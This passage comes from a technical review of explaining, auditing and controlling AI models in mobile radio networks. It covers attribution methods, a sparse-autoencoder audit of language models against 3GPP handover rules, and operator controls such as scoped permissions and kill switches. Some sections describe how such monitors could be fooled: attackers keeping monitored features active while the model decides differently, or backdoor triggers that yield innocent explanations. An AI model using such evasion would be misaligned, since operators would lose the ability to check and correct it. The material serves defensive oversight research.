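The experiment produced explanations for only one model, a neural network for sequences of measurements. Its inputs were the recent download speed, the share of data blocks that arrived with errors, how densely the base station packed data into the signal, the received power, and the signal strength relative to interference and noise. The model forecasts speed but changes no settings, so none of the explanations covered a control decision. The traffic came in regular bursts, which are much easier to forecast than the traffic from a crowd leaving a stadium.

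Basaran and Dressler compared three techniques:

- **Attention.** The neural network contains weights that determine how much it uses each past moment. In one forecast it gave a weight of 0.7 to a single moment. The weights are almost free to read, but here they covered only time, not the individual measurements.
- **Attention with integrated gradients.** The software moves all the inputs in small steps from their reference values to their current ones. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each input. An input's share is its average response multiplied by its total change. Basaran and Dressler used five steps and combined the results with the attention weights.
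- **SHAP.** The software estimated Shapley values from 16 runs of the model.

### Fidelity, delay and computing cost

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model actually does. To measure this, Basaran and Dressler turned each attribution into a simple weighted sum of the inputs. They then compared its results with the model's for inputs close to the current ones:

*R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between model and weighted sum) / (sum of squared differences between model and its own average)*

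A score of 1 means that the weighted sum reproduces the model perfectly near that point. Integrated gradients scored about 0.7 to 0.9 over time. It scored higher than SHAP in 99% of the time windows, with a median advantage of 0.41, and higher than attention alone in 93%, with a median advantage of 0.17.

The paper's results for attention and SHAP are inconsistent. In the text, attention has the lowest scores, below 0.4, and SHAP scores 0.4 to 0.7. But integrated gradients has an advantage of 0.41 over SHAP and only 0.17 over attention, which implies that SHAP was the least faithful. Integrated gradients scores highest either way, but an operator could not use the paper to choose between the other two. SHAP was also at a disadvantage because its results varied between runs with only 16 samples and became stable with more.

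The delays are averages of 100 runs, except that Basaran and Dressler timed SHAP separately from the live system and estimated its GPU load:

| Technique | Forecast | Explanation | Total | GPU load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.1 ms | – | 5.3 ms | 63% |
| Attention | 5.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | 70% |
| Attention with integrated gradients | 5.2 ms | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms | 73% |
| SHAP, 16 runs | 5.2 ms | About 15 ms | About 20.4 ms | 86% |

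An average of 8.1 milliseconds is good for a detailed explanation, but it does not show how long the slowest ones took. The total processing time would also grow with the number of phones. If a cell had 200 phones and needed a forecast for each phone every 0.1 seconds, the software would have to produce 2,000 explanations a second. At 2.8 milliseconds each, one second's explanations would take 5.6 seconds to produce, unless the GPU can process many of them together.

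### Explanations and radio deadlines

*dApps* (Lacava, Bonati and colleagues, 2025) lists the time available for different kinds of control. The table compares these limits with the Berlin results.

| Decision | Time allowed | Integrated gradients (8.1 ms) | SHAP (about 20 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network policies | More than 1 second | Fast enough | Fast enough |
| Handovers and load balancing | 10 ms to 1 second | Fast enough | Too slow near the lower limit |
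| Scheduling and aiming beams | Less than 10 ms | Fast enough only near the upper limit | Too slow |
| Choosing how densely to pack data | Less than 1 ms | Too slow | Too slow |

Scheduling is harder than the table suggests, because a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the time available for a single decision, according to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore proposed dApps, applications that run inside the base station. Lacava and colleagues built dApps whose full control cycle averaged less than 0.45 milliseconds. Adding even an attention-based explanation, which takes 0.6 milliseconds, would more than double that time.

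The software can still explain a fast decision afterwards if the operator has saved the inputs and the model version. Each explanation takes 2.8 milliseconds, so the software could keep up with about one in three decisions from a base station with one-millisecond slots. These later explanations would help an investigator but could not stop a bad decision. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) reports that a SHAP summary of a model's behaviour across many decisions can take hours.

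Soundrarajan and colleagues also argued that explanations alone do not guarantee reliable operation, and tested a faster check on an xApp that divides a base station's capacity among three network slices every 250 milliseconds. They trained decision trees, which are sets of readable if-then rules, to guess a user's slice from that user's measurements. If the xApp treats each slice distinctively, the trees should usually guess correctly. The trees were correct for 82% of samples with an xApp trained for high speeds and 91% with one trained for short delays.

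At 82% accuracy, an alarm for every wrong guess would sound about 43 times a minute for a single user, so an operator would have to watch for a rise in the error rate instead. The check also tests only whether the xApp behaves consistently, so it could miss a mistake that the xApp learned in training and repeats every time.

### Whether the attributions are faithful

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) explains that researchers have no correct answers to compare attributions with. They rely on indirect tests, such as removing the inputs with the largest shares and measuring how much the output changes. But the output may change a lot simply because the model was never trained on data with those inputs missing.

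Explanation methods also often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. They report that integrated gradients passed a basic test that some other methods failed, because its attributions changed when researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones.

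Another problem arises when inputs rise and fall together, as received power and signal quality often do, because two equally accurate models can then rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can do all three of the following: reflect each model faithfully, stay stable when engineers retrain the model, and put every input in order. It found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining can reverse their order half the time.

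A sudden shift in the inputs a model relies on after an update may therefore be a harmless effect of retraining. Caraker and colleagues reduced reversals to less than 1% by averaging attributions over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable inputs. Their method helps establish which inputs matter for a task in general, but an investigator needs to know what the one model in the base station relied on when it failed.

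### Whether engineers decide better

No published study appears to have tested whether network engineers make better decisions with attributions. The closest work comes from optical networks, where a model predicts the signal quality of a planned connection. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn SHAP values into text, and two experts rated 40 of these explanations. Adding information on how inputs interact raised the average usefulness rating from 3.77 to 4.38 out of 5. The experts judged 97.5% of the texts correct, meaning that the text matched the SHAP values, not that the model's prediction was right.

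The same group considers raw SHAP values hard to interpret without AI expertise. In a further study, *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), four experts rated 40 explanations. Both studies measured opinions about the text without having an engineer accept or reject a connection.

Tests in network security come closer to real decisions. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people without professional experience classified possible intrusions 21.1% more accurately with an assistant that displayed SHAP attributions. The assistant also chose which other information to show, so the gain may not have come from the attributions. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts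 correctly 65% of the time when the AI displayed only its confidence, and 82% when they could also open a written explanation. The test did not include attributions or a group without any explanation.

Explanations have not always helped in other fields. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that an AI's prediction made people more accurate, but that adding an explanation made no significant difference. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations did not improve accuracy but made people rely on the AI more. If network engineers reacted the same way, they would approve more wrong decisions by the model.

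*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reported a more favourable result. Factory workers and radiologists who saw an AI score with a heatmap of the image areas behind it performed better than those who saw only the score. This benefit may not carry over to network engineers, because a radiologist can directly examine the area a heatmap marks, while an attribution to signal quality gives an engineer nothing similar to look at.

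A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give engineers a mix of good and faulty forecasts, show attributions to half of the engineers, and count how often each group accepted a bad forecast or rejected a good one.

### Attributions as automatic warnings

Engineers could read only a small fraction of these explanations, but software can process them all. Researchers have already used explanations to correct a model automatically. *EXPLORA* (2023), tested on the Colosseum emulator, connects an xApp's actions with the measurements that led to them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), it uses these connections to find actions that worsen performance and replace them.

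In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (September 2026), Perin, Rossi and colleagues proposed a similar use of attributions in intrusion detection. Their software would record the attributions over a period of normal operation, then compare them with those from a moving window of recent traffic. A large difference would raise an alarm, and engineers could retrain the detector before its accuracy visibly fell. The attributions could also guide the response to an intrusion alert. If the alert came mainly from one kind of traffic, the network could restrict that traffic instead of cutting off the user. It could refer unfamiliar patterns to a person.

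Perin and colleagues hypothesize that attributions could reveal drift earlier, but they did not measure this. They expect attributions to help most when the inputs look the same but their relationship to the output has changed. This can work if the model keeps learning, or if each input looks normal but the combinations are new. It cannot work for a fixed model that receives exactly the same mix of inputs, because its attributions will be the same too. For instance, if attackers learned to imitate normal traffic perfectly, neither the detector's output nor its attributions would change. Retraining, by contrast, causes a false alarm, so the operator would need a new baseline after each update.

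Automatic responses also make the explaining software a target for attackers. Perin and colleagues describe attacks that change the attributions without changing the model's output, and hidden triggers that produce an innocent-looking explanation when the model misbehaves. They want the explaining software to be as secure as the detector, and each attribution to come with an estimate of how reliable the decision is.

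Even accurate attributions can miss a rule that a model applies only in rare conditions. Suppose the traffic predictor has learned to forecast almost no traffic on 29 February. On every other day, the date's share of the attribution is close to zero and the explanations look normal. To find the rule beforehand, engineers would have to test that date or inspect the features inside the model.

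## A proposal to audit a model's internals against 3GPP rules

In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) of Brunel University London proposed "mechanistic auditing" for language models that make network decisions. They want operators to find the internal features that track a 3GPP rule, check that the model's decisions depend on them, and then monitor those features during every live decision. They have tried the first two steps on a small model with recorded data, but the third is still only a proposal.

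The proposal is based on the premise that existing tests examine only what a model decides. An operator can compare the model's outputs with the specification, run it in shadow mode or introduce it in a few cells first. A model that follows the rule and one that relies on a coincidence in its training data can both pass these tests, but the second may fail when conditions change.

Jiang and colleagues worry most about networks in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, because a reasoning error can then spread while the final result still looks plausible. *CRAFT* (2026) cites a telecoms benchmark in which even the strongest language models recovered less than a third of the time after inheriting flawed reasoning from an earlier step.

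### The A3 handover rule

Jiang and colleagues use a handover rule called event A3 as their example. A phone compares the cell that serves it with the neighbouring cells and reports when a neighbour becomes clearly stronger. 3GPP's 4G specification, reproduced in *Event A/Event B*, gives this condition:

*Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off*

*Mn* is the neighbouring cell's measured signal and *Mp* is the serving cell's. *Ofn*, *Ocn*, *Ofp* and *Ocp* are corrections for particular frequencies and cells. *Hys* (the hysteresis) and *Off* (the offset) are margins that keep a brief fluctuation from causing a handover.

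Phones measure signals in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which values closer to zero are stronger and 3 decibels (dB) more means about twice the power. Narayana, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling AI-Native Mobility in 6G*, recorded the settings of a commercial 5G network in Chennai, where the offset was 3 dB and the hysteresis 2 dB. With these margins and all four corrections at zero, the rule gives different answers for two neighbours:

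| | Strong neighbour | Weaker neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cell | −98 dBm | −98 dBm |
| Neighbour | −91 dBm | −95 dBm |
| Left side: neighbour − 2 | −93 | −97 |
| Right side: serving cell + 3 | −95 | −95 |
| Does A3 hold? | Yes, −93 is greater than −95 | No, −97 is less than −95 |

A model might be trained on data from a town where every phone with a serving signal below −97 dBm had a much stronger neighbouring cell. It could learn to hand over whenever the serving signal is below −97 dBm, without comparing it with the neighbour's. It would get the first case right and pass any test that used data from that town. In the second case it would also hand over, but to a cell that is only slightly stronger, and the phone might soon have to switch back.

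### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network trained to separate the concepts.

Like the pair of networks that compresses channel reports, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder makes the list longer. Each entry in the new list is a feature, and almost all entries are zero at any moment. The decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few features that remain:

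*activations ≈ strength of feature 1 × direction 1 + strength of feature 2 × direction 2 + …*

For each feature, the autoencoder learns a list of numbers called a direction. It is trained to rebuild the original activations as closely as possible while using few features.

A model with only two activations can illustrate this. Suppose that their current values are (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned three directions:

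- Feature A: (1, 0)
- Feature B: (0, 1)
- Feature C: (0.6, 0.8)

The autoencoder could rebuild the activations from features A and B, as 3 × A + 4 × B, or from feature C alone, as 5 × C. Both are exact, but training favors the second because it needs only one feature. If C is strong whenever the A3 condition holds and weak otherwise, an engineer can label it "A3".

The example also shows the method's main weakness. The autoencoder learns C because it gives the shorter description, but the model may actually compute with A and B. Engineers therefore need further evidence that a feature affects the model's decisions.

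### From a 3GPP clause to a check on each decision

The first step is to find the relevant features. Engineers turn a clause of the specification into a short program, called a detector, which returns "true" or "false" for any set of measurements. For A3, the detector checks whether the A3 inequality holds. Engineers give the model many scenarios and record how strongly each feature responds. A feature counts as aligned with A3 if it responds strongly when the rule holds and weakly when it fails. A statistical test guards against chance matches, which are likely when engineers compare thousands of features with many rules.

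In the second step, engineers remove the features aligned with A3 from the model's calculation and measure how much its accuracy drops. This tests whether the features influence the model's decisions, since a feature can track A3 without doing so. Removing many features harms almost any model, so Jiang and colleagues require two comparisons. Removing the same number of random features must do much less harm, and removing the A3 features must harm handover decisions much more than other decisions.

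**Step 3: check each live decision.** The detectors first establish which rules hold for the current measurements. The audit then reads the matching features and compares them with the decision. With the strong neighbour at −91 dBm, the result falls into one of three cases:

| Case | A3 features | Decision | What happened inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Active | Hand over | It detected the condition and acted on it |
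| Shortcut | Inactive | Hand over | It reached the right answer without using the rule |
| Routing failure | Active | Stay | It detected the condition but did not act on it |

The model from the town would fall into the second case. The audit would flag its handover, even though a checker that compares decisions with the A3 rule would approve it. The same checker would detect a routing failure without access to the model's internals, but the audit would also help engineers locate the fault. In a routing failure, the model reads the measurements correctly, so the fault lies between detecting the condition and choosing the action.

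For the weaker neighbour at −95 dBm, the audit would look for features that track "A3 not triggered", which Jiang and colleagues treat as a separate concept. Normally, these features are active and the phone stays connected to its current cell.

### A separate agent for verification

Jiang and colleagues propose building these checks into the network, a design they call audit-native. A verification agent would audit the agents that control the network, but it could not change any settings. In an O-RAN network, it would run as an xApp beside the applications it checks. An rApp would maintain the library of detectors, send alerts to staff and start recertification when necessary.

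The verification agent certifies a model before it enters the network. Every rule relevant to the model's decisions must have at least one aligned feature and pass both comparisons in Step 2. The agent rejects a model that reaches correct answers through shortcuts, no matter how well it scores in ordinary tests. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a regulator could accept the certification report as evidence. The report could accompany whatever decision logs the law requires.

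Once the model is in use, the agent checks its decisions in one of two modes:

- **Monitoring.** The agent records the case for each decision without delaying it. It alerts staff when the share of shortcuts and routing failures among recent decisions exceeds a limit set by the operator.
- **Blocking.** The agent stops every decision that it classes as a shortcut or a routing failure, and conventional software decides instead. Jiang and colleagues call this "gating".

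The paper argues that the verification agent deserves trust partly because its detectors come from published, numbered versions of 3GPP specifications, so an investigator can trace each verdict to a clause. Operators can also test the agent on models with a known flaw. For example, they could train one model to use the −97 dBm shortcut and another to follow A3, then count how often the agent tells them apart. The paper proposes this test but does not report carrying it out.

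They also argue that the agent fails safely. A false alarm wastes staff time or loses the benefit of one AI decision, and a missed fault leaves the network no worse off than without the audit. That is true as long as the operator changes nothing else. If the operator gives the model more cells or drops other checks because of the certificate, a missed fault can do more damage than before.

The verification agent must also be able to read the activations of every model it checks. O-RAN suppliers do not have to reveal how their applications work, and many commercial language models run on their owners' servers, so the operator receives only the output. An operator that wants such an audit would have to require access to the activations in its purchase contracts.

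### The case study

Jiang and colleagues tested the first two steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model with about 600 million parameters. They wrote 5,000 tasks from 4G signalling logs recorded in field tests. Some tasks required the model to find a value in the measurements, others to compare values or reason in several steps. They used 500 tasks to adapt the model to signalling, 3,500 to train the autoencoder and 1,000 for testing.

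After the adaptation, the model answered 59.2% of the test tasks correctly, up from 10.0%. The autoencoder had eight features for each of the model's activations and allowed 32 features to be active at once. The researchers applied it at eight layers, from the first to the last.

They wrote detectors for 15 concepts and found aligned features for 12 of them:

- five bands of signal strength
- a neighbour stronger than the serving cell
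- A3 triggered, and A3 not triggered
- the handover procedure
- three patterns of movement between cells

The other three concepts described the type of place where the phone was. Jiang and colleagues explain that these give context for a task but do not determine its answer.

At the first layer, 151 features, about half of the active ones, matched at least one concept. This share is a poor measure of a model's ability, since it was between 45% and 52% in all eight language models the researchers compared, including two that answered fewer than one task in ten correctly.

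The removal tests gave much stronger evidence:

| Tasks | Features removed | Drop in accuracy | Drop with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test tasks | All aligned features at the last layer | 55.0 points (59.2% to 4.2%) | 12.4 points (59.2% to 46.8%) |
| 200 handover tasks | The 58 handover features | 96 points (96% to 0%) | Less than 2 points |
| 200 other tasks | The 58 handover features | 8.5 points | Less than 2 points |

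Removing the handover features hurt performance on handover tasks about 11 times as much as on other tasks. The A3 features were less specific: removing them lowered scores by 100 points on tasks that involved A3 and by 20.5 points on the rest, a ratio of about 5. In a second model, Gemma-2-2B, the ratio for handovers was about 10, so the effect is not unique to Qwen.

These results show that the model's handover answers depend on the features found in Step 1. It is less certain that those features represent the handover rule. The detectors use event flags and scenario labels recorded with each task, as well as signal strengths. If the model could read the same flags in the task's text, a feature might respond to the words "A3 triggered" rather than to a comparison of −93 and −95. Jiang and colleagues could rule this out by giving the model only the measurements.

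An accuracy of 0% is also lower than one would expect from a model that has only lost a rule, since guessing would get about half right on questions with two possible answers. The removal may have prevented the model from writing a usable answer to handover questions. A sample of its wrong answers would help to show whether this happened.

The random comparison could also be stricter. If the random features were mostly weak, removing them would do less harm anyway. A fairer test would compare the aligned features with unrelated ones that are equally active.

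The model answered 408 of the 1,000 test tasks wrongly, yet the conditions for certification include no minimum accuracy. A model could use the right features and still make too many mistakes to control a network. Jiang and colleagues present their audit as an addition to output tests, and an operator would need both.

### False alarms and the cost of checking

The case study did not include Step 3, so the audit's false alarm rate is unknown. Handover data suggest that routing failures could be a particular problem. The A3 rule sets when a phone sends a report, and the network then decides whether to move the phone to another cell. Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks*, drove more than 15,000 kilometres across the United States and recorded 239,163 reports of A3 and other events. Depending on the operator, between 69% and 87% of the reports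 led to no handover.

Narayana and colleagues also found cases in Chennai where A3 held but the phone stayed in its cell. They list reasonable explanations, such as load balancing between cells or a neighbour that was strong enough only briefly. If a model rightly keeps 300 phones in their cell because the neighbouring cell is full, an audit that checks only the A3 rule would report 300 routing failures. In blocking mode, conventional software would take over those decisions, and if it also followed A3 alone, it would send all 300 phones to the full cell.

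Jiang and colleagues describe blocking as safe because the network returns to logic that 3GPP defines. But according to Ghoshal and colleagues, 3GPP standardises the procedures and lets operators choose the settings that make up their handover policy. The fallback would therefore have to include the operator's own rules on load, and the library would need detectors for those rules.

Timing causes further errors. In Chennai, A3 has to hold for 256 milliseconds before the phone reports it, which is about 13 measurements in a row at one every 20 milliseconds. A detector that checks one measurement at a time would return "true" at the first and predict a handover too early. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of a live network must evaluate each decision together with the ones before it.

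Even a small rate of false alarms would make gradual changes hard to notice. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is a real shortcut, and the audit catches 90% of these shortcuts and wrongly flags 1% of the good decisions.

| | Flags per 10,000 decisions | Flags per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | About 109 | About 10,890 |
| Twice as many shortcuts | About 118 | About 11,780 |
| Typical random variation | About 10 either way | About 100 either way |

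Staff could not detect the increase from 10,000 decisions because it is smaller than the random variation. It would be obvious after a million decisions, but the operator would have to wait longer for the alarm. Only about 8% of the decisions flagged in normal operation would be real shortcuts.

Nobody has measured the overhead of blocking on a real radio controller either. Jiang and colleagues expect it to be low, because the model has already calculated the activations and the verification agent needs only some of the features. But the language model itself may use up the time that an xApp has to act, leaving none for an audit. *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026) compared models that interpret requests for an open radio network. In its radio tests, none of the results from one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, were enforced in time.

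### How faithful the features are

Jiang and colleagues say the autoencoder is the only learned part of their audit, and concede that public benchmarks do not yet show whether its features capture what a model actually computes. Several studies from 2026 give reasons for caution.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many each type found. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7–9%. Jiang and colleagues used TopK, the best choice by this measure. But all four types found mostly the common features, so an audit is most likely to miss rules that a model seldom uses, such as one for 29 February.

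Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions that had to keep some of their parts close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored almost as well:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well short descriptions predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
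| How cleanly changing features edits one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Chanin (2026) reached a similar conclusion about SAEBench, the standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Scores on two of its measures can get worse as an SAE is trained longer, and most of the others do not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Two auditors of the same model could therefore end up monitoring different features.

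Features can also respond to wording instead of meaning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to indicate reasoning. In 22 combinations of models, layers and data, between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text without reasoning. Jiang and colleagues could run the same kind of test by adding "handover" to a task in which A3 does not hold. If the A3 features became active, they would be responding to the word.

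The removal tests in Step 2 address part of this criticism, because they show that a group of features affects the answers. But Jiang and colleagues removed the 58 handover features together, and some of them may have no effect on their own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested features one by one. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 features that matched a concept had no effect on the output, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded one. A feature with no effect is a poor one to monitor, because it can stay active while the model's answer depends on something else. Testing each of the 58 features separately would show which ones belong in the audit.

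A more encouraging result concerns the information that an autoencoder preserves. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced a language model's activations with the rebuilt ones and derived an upper limit on the original model's loss, a measure of how poor its predictions are. In simplified form:

*model's loss ≤ loss with rebuilt activations + average change due to rebuilding + Δ × share of inputs that need unfamiliar features + margin for sampling*

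Δ is the largest change in loss that a single input can cause. The limit was informative for all three models tested, meaning that it was below the loss of a model that guesses every word with equal probability. That is a modest standard, and it concerns only the model's predictions, not the meaning of individual features. For one model, Llama-3-8B, the later layers gave much better results than the early ones, which suggests that the choice of layer could also matter for a network audit.

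In a live network, the third term on the right would rise if a new district or a new type of base station produced inputs that need unfamiliar features. An operator could then stop relying on the audit there until engineers had trained the autoencoder on data from the new conditions.

### Updates and attacks

The list of features to monitor is valid for only one version of a model. Jiang and colleagues warn that even fine-tuning, a small round of further training, may make it useless, so engineers would have to repeat the first two steps. An operator with 20 audited models and monthly updates would need 240 certifications a year. General measures of similarity are not enough to show that the list is still valid, because two versions can be almost identical overall and still differ in the few monitored features. Jiang and colleagues want a less demanding test of those features alone, which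 does not exist yet.

Operators would feel pressure to skip certification for urgent repairs. If a supplier fixes a fault during an outage, the operator can install the new version without a valid audit or keep the faulty one until the tests are complete. It could also use the conventional fallback during testing, if the fallback can still carry the traffic.

An attacker who manipulates a model would probably change its internal features, which the audit might detect. But an attacker who knows which features the operator monitors could keep them active while the model decides on another basis, so that every decision looks normal. Repeating the removal test on recent traffic could reveal that the decisions no longer depend on those features. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how much harder this would make an attack.

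### Decisions without a 3GPP rule

The audit can check only decisions for which someone has written a detector. An inequality such as A3 is easy to program. Other procedures depend on earlier messages, so their detectors would have to track the whole exchange. The case study covers 4G, and the library would need new detectors for 5G and for the AI functions that 3GPP is now adding.

3GPP has no rule for many important decisions, such as how many cells an operator may switch off on a quiet evening or how much capacity it should keep for an accident. The operator could write detectors for its own requirements but, as in the suburb, only for those it had thought of. The audit would also have missed the loop on the main road, where each application followed its own rule correctly.

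The method also applies only to language models, which have a small role in radio networks so far. *Sequence Models for Layer-3 Protocol Emulation* (2026) describes one line of research in which language models explain network records or answer questions about standards without sending messages to the network. A more radical proposal would replace the software that handles radio signalling with a language model, and an audit of signalling rules would be most useful for that kind of model.

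Many AI controllers in radio networks instead use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Jiang and colleagues say their method does not work for these controllers. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer an alternative, DeRAN, which translates them into rules that people can read. For handovers, DeRAN condenses 19 measurements into five concepts, including the signal quality and load of the target cell. It then learns rules that imitate the original controller. A rule might be "if the target signal is strong and the target cell has room, hand over".

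The rules replace the original controller, so an engineer who reads them is reading the logic that makes the decisions. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this. On a live 5G test network, the rules performed less well than the original controller, achieving 87% of its reward for handovers and 78% for dividing capacity between network slices.

Parts of DeRAN remain hidden because small neural networks still calculate the five concepts. An engineer can read "the target cell has room" without knowing how the software reached that judgement. The original controller also keeps learning in the background, and DeRAN keeps adjusting the rules to match it, so an operator that approved the rules would have to check days later whether they had changed.

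## The operators' list of controls for network agents

An operator that cannot inspect a supplier's model can still limit what the model may change. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, which the mobile operators in the NGMN Alliance published in August 2026, lists such limits for AI agents. The alliance expects operators to hold off on Level 4 autonomy until they trust the AI as they would an experienced engineer. The alliance does not write standards, so its list is not binding, but its members include the companies that would buy the agents.

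In the alliance's design, agents plan changes over longer periods and leave the fast decisions to existing software. The agents use rApps and other controllers as tools, and each tool keeps the limits it already has.

### How often language models choose the wrong action

Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *6G Needs Agents*, tested language models on 3,722 questions about drones connected to a 6G network. Each question described the state of the network, its policies and what several agents had done so far. The model then chose one of four answers to a problem such as which network slice to use or how to resolve a conflict. Guessing would get about 25% right.

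| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2, compressed | 24 billion | 77.4% | 0.43 s |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 77.1% | 32.5 s |
| RNJ-1 | 8 billion | 70.0% | 0.50 s |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 62.7% | 0.24 s |
| SmolLM2, compressed | 135 million | 22.4% | 0.12 s |

The times come from repeated runs of a single question. Qwen3.6 was slow mainly because it wrote about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), while the other four models wrote 7 to 11. Even the fastest model in the table would be far too slow to schedule phones, but several could plan changes that take minutes.

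The best model got about 840 questions wrong. If a plan required five such decisions and the errors were independent, only 28% of its plans would be entirely correct. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which would probably do better, but an operator that wants to run agents on its own modest equipment may be limited to models of this size.

On a selected set of harder tasks, RNJ-1 found the right answer at least once in five attempts for 87.5% of the questions. Repeated attempts are less useful than this result makes them seem, because an operator would still need a way to tell which of the five answers was right.

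Ferrag and colleagues concluded that networks should separate an agent's reasoning from its authority to act, so that the agent proposes a change and other software decides whether to apply it. The NGMN Alliance divides these checks into three phases, which an invented example can illustrate.

### Before the change

Every Saturday, a harbour market crowds six cells along the quay, each of which has a quieter neighbour inland. An agent plans to move some phones to the inland cells by changing the handover settings on all 12.

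The agent first proves its identity with a credential it keeps for its lifetime, so the operator can link it to its past actions. This keeps out programs that impersonate the agent. It does not help if the genuine agent has a bad plan, or if an attacker has hidden instructions in text the agent reads.

Next, the agent breaks its plan into specific technical actions and requests permission for each. The NGMN Alliance wants permissions to be narrow and to expire soon after use. Here, the permission might allow changes of up to 6 decibels to one setting in 12 named cells for 15 minutes. In a network of 60,000 cells, that limits a mistake to one cell in 5,000.

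The short permission also means that if the change causes trouble after half an hour, the agent no longer has the right to undo it. The operator therefore needs separate software that can restore the old settings at any time.

The next three controls are policy checks. The first examines the request for safety and validity, the second compares the plan with the operator's rules, and the third examines the final commands, because a language model can invent a command that does not follow from its plan. The third check rejects a command if the agent writes 60 decibels instead of 6, but it accepts −6, which is within the allowed range even though it would move phones from the quiet cells to the crowded ones.

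A trial in a digital twin would probably catch that mistake, since the simulated quay cells would fill up. But a twin's predictions are only as accurate as its model of the network. Suppose a cruise ship moored at the quay overnight and is blocking the signal from one of the inland cells. The twin's model doesn't include the ship, so it predicts that the usual 0.4% of calls will drop, when 2% will actually drop in the two cells beside the ship.

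The alliance says the industry still has to work out requirements for digital twins, so operators have no agreed measure of when a twin is accurate enough. They could compare a twin's forecasts with measurements after every change and stop relying on it in areas where the two differ. For critical changes, the alliance suggests that a person or an automated certification step might also have to approve the plan.

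### During the change

While the agent works, software monitors both the agent and the network. If it detects the agent requesting data about cells outside the harbour, or a network measurement crossing a limit, it isolates the agent and restores the previous settings.

A limit can miss a local fault if the operator applies it only to an average. Suppose the software raises an alarm when more than 1% of calls drop. If it checks each pair of cells, the 2% drop rate beside the ship sets off the alarm. If it checks only the harbour average, and all six pairs carry the same number of calls, the result is (2% + 5 × 0.4%) / 6 = 0.67%, and no alarm sounds. Optus similarly missed its failed emergency calls because it monitored only a national total.

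Monitoring also misses anything that nobody measures. If the ship interferes only with calls from inside a ferry terminal, and few people there phone at that hour, the drop rate may hardly change.

The NGMN Alliance also proposes a trust score for each agent, based on measures such as the accuracy of its decisions and the share of its changes that succeed. Results would count for less as they aged. An agent with a high score would get more freedom, and one whose score fell would lose some.

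This would help an operator notice an agent that is getting worse, but it is a weaker reason to give an agent more freedom. Like the earlier successes behind Rogers's low risk rating, 50 ordinary market days would not show that the agent can handle a ship at the quay. Operators could reduce this danger by scoring each kind of task separately and keeping the limits on critical changes whatever the score.

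### Why a kill switch should not stop everything at once

The alliance wants staff to have a kill switch, which software could also trigger when an agent crosses a "red line", such as a security breach. The system must then shut down in a controlled sequence that protects the live network and saves the logs.

The handover settings show why. Each quay cell and its inland neighbour need matching changes, and the agent sends them one after the other:

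| State of the pair | The quay cell hands a phone inland when | The inland cell hands it back when |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The inland signal is more than 2 dB stronger | The quay signal is more than 2 dB stronger |
| After both commands | The quay signal is less than 4 dB stronger | The quay signal is more than 8 dB stronger |
| Stopped after the first command | The quay signal is less than 4 dB stronger | The quay signal is more than 2 dB stronger |

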